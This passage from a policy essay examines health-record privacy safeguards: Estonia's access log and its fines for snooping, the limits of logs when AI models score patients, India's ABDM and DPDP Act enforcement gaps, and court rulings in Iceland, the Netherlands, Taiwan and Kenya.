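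Advice protects patients only if those who hold their data ask for it. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London sent 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, to test an app that detects kidney injury. The trust treated the testing as part of the patients' own care and did not apply to the advisory group first.

### Estonia's access log

Estonian hospitals and clinics have sent summaries of their care to one national health information system since 2008. Patients log in to the Terviseportaal website with the digital identity they also use for banking and tax. The site's data tracker page lists who has opened their records, from which institution and when. The system stores digital fingerprints of the log, so an administrator who deleted an entry would leave a trace.

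Staff may open a record only when their work requires it, which usually means that they are treating the patient. Estonian law treats all information about care as equally confidential, as Andmekaitse Inspektsioon (2025), the country's data protection authority, explained in a letter about a worker who had opened a record after the treatment ended. These rules also apply to hospitals' own computer systems, but the national tracker doesn't cover those systems, so a patient who suspects that somebody read her file there has to ask the hospital.

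A patient who finds an unfamiliar name in the tracker first asks the institution, which has 30 days to reply, and can then complain to the authority. The name may belong to a doctor covering for a colleague on holiday. In Kuutma (2024), *Mis saab, kui arstid teevad uudishimupäringuid?*, a lawyer at the authority reports that most complaints are about "curiosity queries" rather than mistakes. A worker who claims to have made a mistake must prove it, for example by showing that two patients have the same name, that someone mistyped an identity code or that faulty software opened the record automatically.

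An access log shows who opened a record, but someone has to match it with another source to find out why, and proof can be hard to find. In one case, a large private clinic told the authority that its staff had opened a patient's record to prepare for an appointment, which is lawful. The patient had cancelled, however, and the clinic believed it kept no record of cancellations. The case took almost half a year and ended when the authority contacted the software supplier and learned that the booking system had been logging cancellations correctly all along.

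### What happened to the people who looked

Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's 2025 report describes nine cases that the inspectorate opened against individual health workers in 2024. The workers included nurses, family doctors and dentists who had opened records out of curiosity or because somebody asked them to. Neither worry about a relative nor a wish to learn from another doctor's treatment excused them.

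| Year | People fined | Range of fines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Nearly all police officers or health workers who searched records without a work reason | €12–280 | €66 |
| 2022 | Individuals, for searches of the health information system | €4–280 | €101 |
| 2024 | Individuals, including health workers | €300–800 for curiosity queries | €475 |

The size of a fine depends on how many records the worker opened, over how long, about how many people and why. The authority treats opening summaries of mental health care as more serious than opening dental charts. A worker who opened one or two summaries about one person on a single occasion usually gets a spoken warning. The most serious individual case in the 2024 report involved a family doctor who told a friend about the health of people who worked for her. The authority usually applies the data protection act when a worker has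 only looked at records, but it fined this doctor 500 euros under a section of the criminal code on unlawful disclosure. *Health care worker*, an entry in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker database of privacy fines, records a fine of 56 euros in 2020 for searching a health database for private research. That worker needed a permit body to decide whether the research justified the access.

These cases are the best evidence in this field that a safeguard catches real misuse. Patients noticed names they didn't know and complained, and the authority punished people who would otherwise probably have escaped. But the authority issued only 35 fines of all kinds between May 2018 and December 2024, and courts annulled two of them. Kuutma cites a newspaper report that dozens of staff at one Tallinn hospital had browsed the same patient's file, so a single incident can involve more people than the authority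 fines in several years.

Evidence that the log deters people is weaker and more recent. The authority reported no decline in snooping in 2024. A year later, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's yearbook, *2025 Aastaraamat*, reported that complaints about curiosity queries had fallen, which the authority took as a sign that health workers were following the rules. That seems more likely than patients having stopped checking their logs, because Estonians were still willing to complain and sent the authority a record number of complaints overall that year. Higher fines may have helped, and the maximum fine for snooping has since doubled to 1,600 euros.

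The yearbook also describes a sharp rise in questions from clinics about whether they may give patients' data to insurers, employers, bailiffs and child protection workers. The authority answers that treating a patient does not by itself entitle a clinic to pass on the patient's data. The organisation requesting the data must cite a specific legal provision, and the clinic must then send as little as possible, which may mean answering one question instead of sending a whole discharge summary. The national tracker lists people who open the record, so a letter from a clinic to an insurer may leave no entry there.

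Logs are also a poor substitute for deciding in advance who may see a record. In November 2020, Estonia's data protection authority discovered that three pharmacy chains let customers of their online shops see another person's current prescriptions by entering that person's identity code. *The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate obliged e-pharmacies to immediately terminate access* (2020), a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that the authority gave the chains one day to stop and threatened a penalty of 100,000 euros. The ABHA number is likely to become as widely known as Estonian identity codes if hospitals attach it to every insurance claim.

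### When the reader is a model

Estonia's access log helps expose misuse because investigators can check whether the person who opened a record had a treatment relationship with the patient. A nurse who reads her neighbour's file without a reason fails that check. A model that scores everybody has no treatment relationship with anyone, so the check can't distinguish lawful scoring from unlawful scoring.

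If a health service uses an AI model to score one million people every week, its access log gains 52 million entries a year, and each patient sees the same 52 lines naming a computer system. An unlawful run of the model would look like all the others. Patients would also have trouble spotting improper access by a person, such as a neighbour's login, among so many routine entries. If the health service ran the model on a copy of the records, the log might contain only a single entry for the export, which no patient could see.

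| Event | What an ordinary log contains | What Meena would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training on her record | One bulk export, at most | The project, its purpose and its permit |
| Scoring her | A system opened her record | Which model, which illness and the result |
| Somebody reading her score | Nothing, if the score is on a separate list | The reader's name and employer |
| Somebody acting on it | Nothing | The decision and who made it |

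A log that patients can read becomes useful again in the third row, where a claims clerk who opens the score of someone with no current claim stands out as clearly as the curious nurse did. This works only if the operator treats a score as part of the patient's record, so that opening it creates a log entry. Otherwise, staff could share a spreadsheet of the 114,000 people flagged in the earlier example without creating any log entries.

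An auditor can do more than a patient to check training and scoring. The permit lists the outcomes a project may predict, and the log, if it is detailed enough, shows which ones the model predicted. An auditor who finds dementia scores in a project permitted to predict only kidney failure has found function creep, even if no patient has complained. A permit body can't make this comparison if it never sees the logs, and an auditor can't make it if the log contains only the word "system".

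AI tools that work for individual staff make access logs even harder to interpret. If a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a patient's history before a two-minute consultation about one prescription, the software may read ten years of notes. The log would show the doctor's name, and the patient might reasonably ask why he had opened her psychiatric records. Operators could avoid this misunderstanding by recording separately what the software read and what the doctor saw.

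### What ABDM has of each

ABDM has part of a permit procedure, because the mission approves or refuses requests for anonymised or de-identified data under clause 29 of its policy. But the clause doesn't require applicants to say who will handle the data or to justify each item, and it doesn't require the mission to publish its decisions. The National Health Authority (NHA), which would decide, is also not neutral, because it runs PM-JAY.

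Even a good permit body inside ABDM would not cover everyone, because from May 2027 an organisation outside the mission can rely on the DPDP Act's research exemption, which requires no permit. A central government body could start with PM-JAY's claims and require a permit for every model trained on them. It would need to be independent of the NHA and to publish its refusals from the first year, so that outsiders could tell whether it was having any effect.

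ABDM is closer to having an access log, because patients can see which organisations have received their data. However, it records only transfers between organisations. Meena can find out that a hospital in Delhi obtained her blood test, but not that a clerk there opened it out of curiosity. Estonia can list individual readers because clinicians read the shared summaries in one central system. In a federated network like ABDM, each hospital's own software would have to supply those entries, and the policy only loosely requires a record of how data are used.

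The logs may not last either. The DPDP rules guarantee that processing logs are kept for only one year, while a registered consent manager must keep its records for seven. Three years after the event, Meena might be able to prove what she had agreed to but not who had opened the record. In Estonia, by contrast, patients can see tracker entries for years. If the government had ordered an organisation under rule 23 to keep a security request secret, the organisation couldn't show Meena that request in any log.

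Scale is another difficulty. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and issued roughly five privacy fines a year. At the same rate per person, India's regulator would issue more than 5,000 a year. Indian patients are also less likely to start the process, because those who don't know they have an ABHA account won't look at its log.

Software could do much of the checking for them. The Healthcare Professionals Registry already gives doctors a number that hospital systems could attach to each view of a record, and the QR check-in records the date of each visit it handles. A hospital's system could match views to visits, which took the Estonian clinic half a year for one patient, and send its privacy officer every view not linked to a visit, referral or claim.

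## Courts, regulators and penalties

Logs and permits can help detect misuse of health records, but a court or regulator has to stop it. A patient can go to court if she has standing, meaning a legal right to bring the case. A regulator can act for patients who lack the money or knowledge to sue, provided it doesn't answer to the organisation that runs the system. Penalties have to exceed what an organisation gains from misuse, or it may treat them as a running cost.

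Courts in Iceland, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Kenya have each stopped or restricted a government's plans for health or welfare data.

### Iceland: a daughter and her father's records

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that let one company build a database of the whole country's health records. In 2000 the government gave the licence to deCODE genetics, which looked for genes linked to disease. The law presumed that people agreed unless they opted out, and about 20,000 people, roughly 7% of the population, opted out. The law made no provision for opting out on behalf of someone who had died.

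Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked Iceland's Director of Health to keep her dead father's records out of the national health database, and the director refused. On 27 November 2003, Iceland's Supreme Court held that she could not act as her father's representative but had standing in her own right, because information about his inherited traits could reveal something about her. The same reasoning fits risk scores, which also use facts about some people to estimate facts about others.

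The court then found that the law protected privacy too weakly. The company would have encrypted people's identity numbers irreversibly, and the judges accepted that this could work, but the law didn't limit which other details could appear beside the encrypted number. Age, home municipality, marital status, education and diagnosis can together identify someone in a country of under 300,000 people. Parliament had left most of the safeguards to the licence and to later decisions by officials, but the court held that the constitution's privacy article required firmer guarantees in the law.

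The ruling formally overturned only the director's refusal, but nobody ever built the database. Many doctors had opposed the project, and deCODE was already doing well with volunteers who gave consent, so the court may have ended a plan that was already failing. A similar question arose in 2013, when deCODE wanted to use its volunteers' DNA and the national family trees to estimate the genes of about 280,000 Icelanders who had never volunteered. The data protection authority refused to allow this without their consent.

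### The Netherlands: a secret risk model

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", linked records from Dutch municipalities, the tax office and benefits agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. Legislation in 2014 allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, benefits and health insurance. A central bureau replaced names with codes and compared the linked records with a risk model. Inspectors received the names of the people it flagged. Cities used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

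A group of civil rights organisations sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets organisations bring cases in the general interest, so they didn't have to find someone whom SyRI had flagged. That would have been difficult, because the state had no duty to tell people it had scored them.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it was biased against people on low incomes or with a migrant background. The state argued that a person always investigated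 before anyone lost a benefit, but the court held that a risk report by itself had a significant effect on someone's private life.

The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. Because the court objected largely to the system's secrecy, its judgment did not rule out a system that disclosed more. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law on data sharing between public bodies. Opponents had nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

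The Dutch judges examined the law behind SyRI's scoring, so their ruling also protected people the system hadn't yet flagged. India's Supreme Court took a narrower approach to Telangana's Samagra Vedika and only ordered officials to recheck cancelled ration cards.

### Taiwan: a deadline for parliament

Taiwan's public insurer has long let researchers use copies of its claims data in which codes replace names. In 2012 campaigners asked the insurer to stop using their own records for anything except insurance. It refused, and they lost in the administrative courts.

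On 12 August 2022, the Constitutional Court upheld the main rule, which allows public bodies and academic institutions to use coded health records for research without consent when the research needs them. But it found that the law lacked an independent body to supervise the use of personal data, clear rules on how the insurer could store and share the data, and a right to opt out of uses beyond insurance.

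The court gave parliament three years to fix this and ruled that, if parliament did nothing, people could then require the insurer to stop supplying their records for other purposes. This gave the government a strong reason to act, because a rush of uncontrolled withdrawals would have harmed research more than an orderly opt-out.

Parliament amended the privacy law in 2023 to provide for an independent data protection commission. In October 2025, two months after the court's deadline, it passed further amendments on the commission's powers. The health ministry drafted a separate law on the insurance data, with a right to opt out. Researchers kept their access throughout, so the ruling is an example of a court adding safeguards to a useful database without closing it.

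### Kenya: an order within a week

On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement that included health data sharing and up to $1.6 billion in planned US funding. The Consumer Federation of Kenya went to the High Court, which on 11 December suspended any transfer or sharing of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal health data under the agreement until it could hear the case. The order did not affect the funding. Kenya's health minister said the country would share only anonymised totals.

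Before granting an interim order like this, a judge asks whether the case is arguable and whether waiting would make a victory useless, but doesn't decide who is right. The second question is easy for health data, because nobody can reliably recall a file once copies exist, as US immigration officials found with the Medicaid data. The Kenyan order had less legal effect than the other three rulings, but it came much sooner.

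| Case | Who sued | Time before the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | A dead patient's daughter | Almost five years after the law passed | Nobody built the database |
| Netherlands | Civil rights groups and a union federation | About six years after the legislation | The government stopped using SyRI |
| Taiwan | Campaigners with records in the database | Ten years after they objected | Parliament had to add safeguards, and research continued |
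| Kenya | A consumer federation | One week after the signing | Data sharing stopped while the case continued |

Standing to sue is probably an Indian patient's smallest obstacle, because India's higher courts accept public interest petitions from people who have suffered no harm themselves. These petitions can be slow, however, and the first one against Aadhaar took six years. The constitutional right to privacy also applies mainly against the state, so for a complaint about a private hospital or insurer, Meena would depend mostly on ABDM's own procedures and the new data protection regulator.

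### What ABDM can do to a rule-breaker

Under clause 32 of the National Digital Health Mission's policy, a patient first complains to the hospital's grievance officer, who has one month to respond. If that fails, she can go to the mission's grievance officer, but the complaint never reaches anyone outside the hospital and the mission. The mission's data protection officer, who must be a government official, is responsible for making sure everybody follows the policy (clause 34.1).

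Under clause 35, the mission may exclude a rule-breaker from ABDM and may suspend or cancel the ID of a hospital, clinic or health professional. But a doctor or facility can keep practising without an ID (clauses 19.3 and 22.3). The last two clauses rightly keep ABDM voluntary, though they also make exclusion a mild penalty. A clinic whose patients pay cash would hardly notice it. Excluding a big public hospital would mostly hurt its patients, who would lose fast check-in and the linking of new records, so officials would be reluctant to do it. Exclusion will become a serious threat only if insurers start to require ABDM IDs for claims.

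Clause 27.3 of the policy also requires an organisation to assess the impact on privacy before it uses new technology or does anything else that risks significant harm. A hospital would have to do this before scoring its patients with an AI model. The assessment must describe the plan, the data, the possible harm and the measures to reduce it.

However, the hospital writes the assessment itself. It has to keep a record, but the clause doesn't require it to publish the document, send it to the mission or wait for approval. People who want a project to go ahead are rarely the best judges of its risks. For example, NHS England's paperwork for the Federated Data Platform left out Palantir's access to patient data.

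### The DPDP timetable and the empty Board

The DPDP Act creates a regulator outside the health system, the Data Protection Board of India. In November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published rules that bring the Act into force in three stages.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Rules for appointing and running the Board |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
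| May 2027 | Notices, security, breach reports, patients' rights, extra duties for the largest data holders, and appeals |

Penalties for most breaches start on 13 May 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). Unless the government amends the timetable, a hospital that misuses records before then faces no penalty from India's Data Protection Board.

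The Board also needs members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not finalised any appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The Board already has work to do, because the ministry announced on 14 November that companies could apply to it to become consent managers. Each applicant needs independent certification that its platform meets standards that the Board may publish.

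Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, describes a growing number of cases in which judges referred litigants to a regulator that was "absent in fact". The government still has until May to fill the Board's seats, and it would be unfair to judge the Board's enforcement before its powers begin. But new members will need time to hire investigators and write procedures, and each month of delay in appointing them makes it less likely that they will be ready.

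The government controls appointments to the Board. A committee of the top civil servants from the electronics and law ministries and two experts chosen by the government recommends the ordinary members. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs a similar committee that recommends the chairperson. The Board also needs the government's approval to hire staff (rule 21).

The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) describes the Data Protection Board as an independent body. Siddiqui (2026) questions that independence in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* Governments appoint regulators in many countries, and the Board has some safeguards. A member with an interest in a case can't vote on it, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. These safeguards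 may work well enough for complaints about private companies, but they are much less convincing when the complaint is about a government agency such as the NHA. The Act also lets the government exempt some agencies altogether.

### Whether the penalties outweigh the gain

The maximum penalties look large.

| Breach | Maximum penalty (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security measures | 2.5 billion |
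| Failing to report a data breach | 2 billion |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | 2 billion |
| Most other breaches, including use without valid consent | 500 million |

The heaviest penalty is for security failures that let intruders in. Function creep usually falls into the last row, because the organisation keeps the data secure but uses it for another purpose.

A penalty deters an organisation that cares only about money if

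*q* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is the gain from misuse, *F* is the penalty and *q* is the chance of having to pay it. Suppose an insurer would gain 200 million rupees by using hospital records to price its policies without permission. Even at the maximum penalty of 500 million rupees, it would expect to lose money only if the chance of a penalty were above 40%. Few regulators come close to that, especially for a misuse that leaves no trace the patient can see. A smaller hospital chain that stood to gain 10 million rupees would need only a 2% chance of the same penalty to be put off.

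A published decision could also harm an insurer's reputation, and so deter it more than the formula implies. When setting a penalty, the Board must also consider whether the organisation profited. Ordering the organisation to delete the resulting model and scores would be more effective, because it would also remove the gain.

Fines work least well against public bodies. In India, all penalties go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account, so if the Board fined the NHA, public money would move from one part of the government to another. Estonia avoids this problem by fining the individual nurse or doctor who improperly viewed records, and Singapore's contact-tracing law made officials liable to imprisonment.

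Patients gain little directly from the Act, which provides no compensation for them. When its main duties begin, it will also repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which lets people claim compensation from companies that handle sensitive data carelessly. Meena's case could also easily take a year, not counting the appeal. She must first complain to the hospital, which can take up to 90 days to respond. The Board then has six months to complete its inquiry and can extend this by up to three months at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions (rule 19).

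### Extra duties for the largest data holders

The central government can name an organisation a "significant data fiduciary" because of the amount or sensitivity of its data, or the risk to people's rights. Rule 13 then requires a privacy impact assessment and an audit every 12 months. Whoever carries them out must send the Board a report of the significant findings. This is a real improvement on clause 27.3, because an outsider sees the results. (India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that the government issued an order this year clarifying the audit duties.)

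Rule 13 also requires a significant data fiduciary to check that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to put people's rights at risk. But the rule applies to software for hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing, and does not list prediction. A lawyer could argue that a risk score modifies or updates a patient's record, but an insurer's lawyer would dispute this. The ministry could settle the matter by adding "analysis or prediction" to the list.

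The NHA is an obvious candidate, since it holds the identity details behind every ABHA account as well as PM-JAY's claims. The Act's definitions include the state, so they don't prevent the government from naming its own agency. Doing so would need no new law, and someone outside the health ministry would then look at how the NHA uses data at least once a year.

### The case before the Supreme Court

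Media groups, including companies linked to the businessmen Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, are challenging the Act in the Supreme Court. On 27 October 2026 the court asked the government to respond to their petition. Their lawyer said that the lack of an exemption for journalism amounted to censorship before publication (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, 2026). The court also asked for a response to the groups' request to suspend the disputed provisions while the case continues (Hindustan Times, *Data protection law challenge*, 2026). It scheduled a hearing for 17 November, together with other pending petitions (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*, 2026).

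The media groups' petition matters to patients, although it isn't about hospitals. Reporters uncovered the sale of English hospital records to actuaries, the wrongly cancelled ration cards in Telangana and the errors in Kenya's income model. An Indian journalist who obtained a leaked list of patients flagged by an insurer would be processing those patients' personal data, and could not realistically ask the insurer to help get their consent.

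The Act has also amended the Right to Information Act, which Indians use to obtain government documents, to give officials a broader ground for withholding personal information. The Press Information Bureau says the change doesn't prevent disclosure, because officials can still release information when the public interest outweighs the harm. That leaves the decision to officials whose own conduct the documents may reveal.

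### The NHA as operator, payer and police

The NHA runs ABDM, sets its rules and decides who has broken them. It also runs PM-JAY, so it pays hospitals that join both schemes, and it benefits from any model that predicts costs or fraud. The health minister chairs its governing board.

Critics can make a strong case that no agency should have all these roles. The government judges the NHA partly by the number of accounts and linked records. If a hospital breaks clause 16.4 by turning away patients without an ABHA number, the NHA would have to punish conduct that helps it meet its own goals. A hospital that thinks the NHA is misusing PM-JAY data may be reluctant to complain, because the NHA pays its bills. If the NHA itself breaks the policy, clause 35 doesn't help, because the NHA can't exclude itself from the network it operates.

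The NHA's legal authority is also limited. When it proposed rules on how long hospitals should keep records, The Bastion, an Indian news site, noted that the government had created the NHA by executive decision, not through an act of parliament. Because *Puttaswamy* requires a basis in law, the site concluded that the NHA could not impose its rules on the whole health sector. The NHA can still set conditions for organisations that choose to join ABDM.

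There is a reasonable case for letting the network's operator also enforce the rules. The people who built the network understand it best and can see faults in the software that an outside lawyer would miss. A single operator can also set one consent format and one security standard for the whole country, whereas several regulators might give a small clinic conflicting instructions. The NHA has also shown, by fining hospitals and removing them from PM-JAY, that it can investigate and punish on a large scale, while the Board had no staff.

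I would give most weight to capacity if all the misuse came from hospitals.

But the NHA had a financial reason to pursue the hospitals that PM-JAY removed, because they had mostly cost the scheme money. It loses no money when a hospital scores its patients without permission. Technical skill also doesn't help when the complaint is about the NHA's own models.

### Proposals for a separate body

India faced this problem in telecommunications in the 1990s, when a government department ran most of the country's phone services while also licensing the private companies that competed with it. Parliament created a separate regulator in 1997. In 2000 it added a tribunal that could decide disputes between the companies and the government, and the government moved its phone services into a company. The same tribunal will hear appeals against the Data Protection Board's decisions.

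The health ministry proposed something similar in 2018, in a draft law called the Digital Information Security in Healthcare Act. It would have set up statutory electronic health authorities at the national and state levels. It would also have barred commercial use of digital health data, even when anonymised, and stopped insurers from insisting on seeing applicants' records. The government later dropped the draft in favour of a general data protection law, and the DPDP Act contains no equivalent rule on insurers.

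The Bastion's article suggested giving the job to the data protection authority that a 2021 bill would have created. That authority could have written detailed regulations. The Board that replaced it in the 2023 Act mainly investigates and punishes, so it can fine a hospital for using records without consent but can't write the standards for a health risk model.

A health data authority could do both and also issue the permits that ABDM lacks. The main objection is that a statute doesn't guarantee a working regulator. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and more than three years later the Board still had no members. A second body could go without members for just as long, and ministers might use the promise of it to postpone simpler measures.

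Some of those measures don't need a new law. The NHA could keep its technical role and send complaints about itself, or about PM-JAY's use of ABDM data, to a panel that it does not appoint or pay. The mission could amend clause 27.3 to require hospitals to publish their impact assessments before they start scoring patients. It could also publish every exclusion under clause 35, with the reasons, as Estonia's data protection authority does with its more serious cases.
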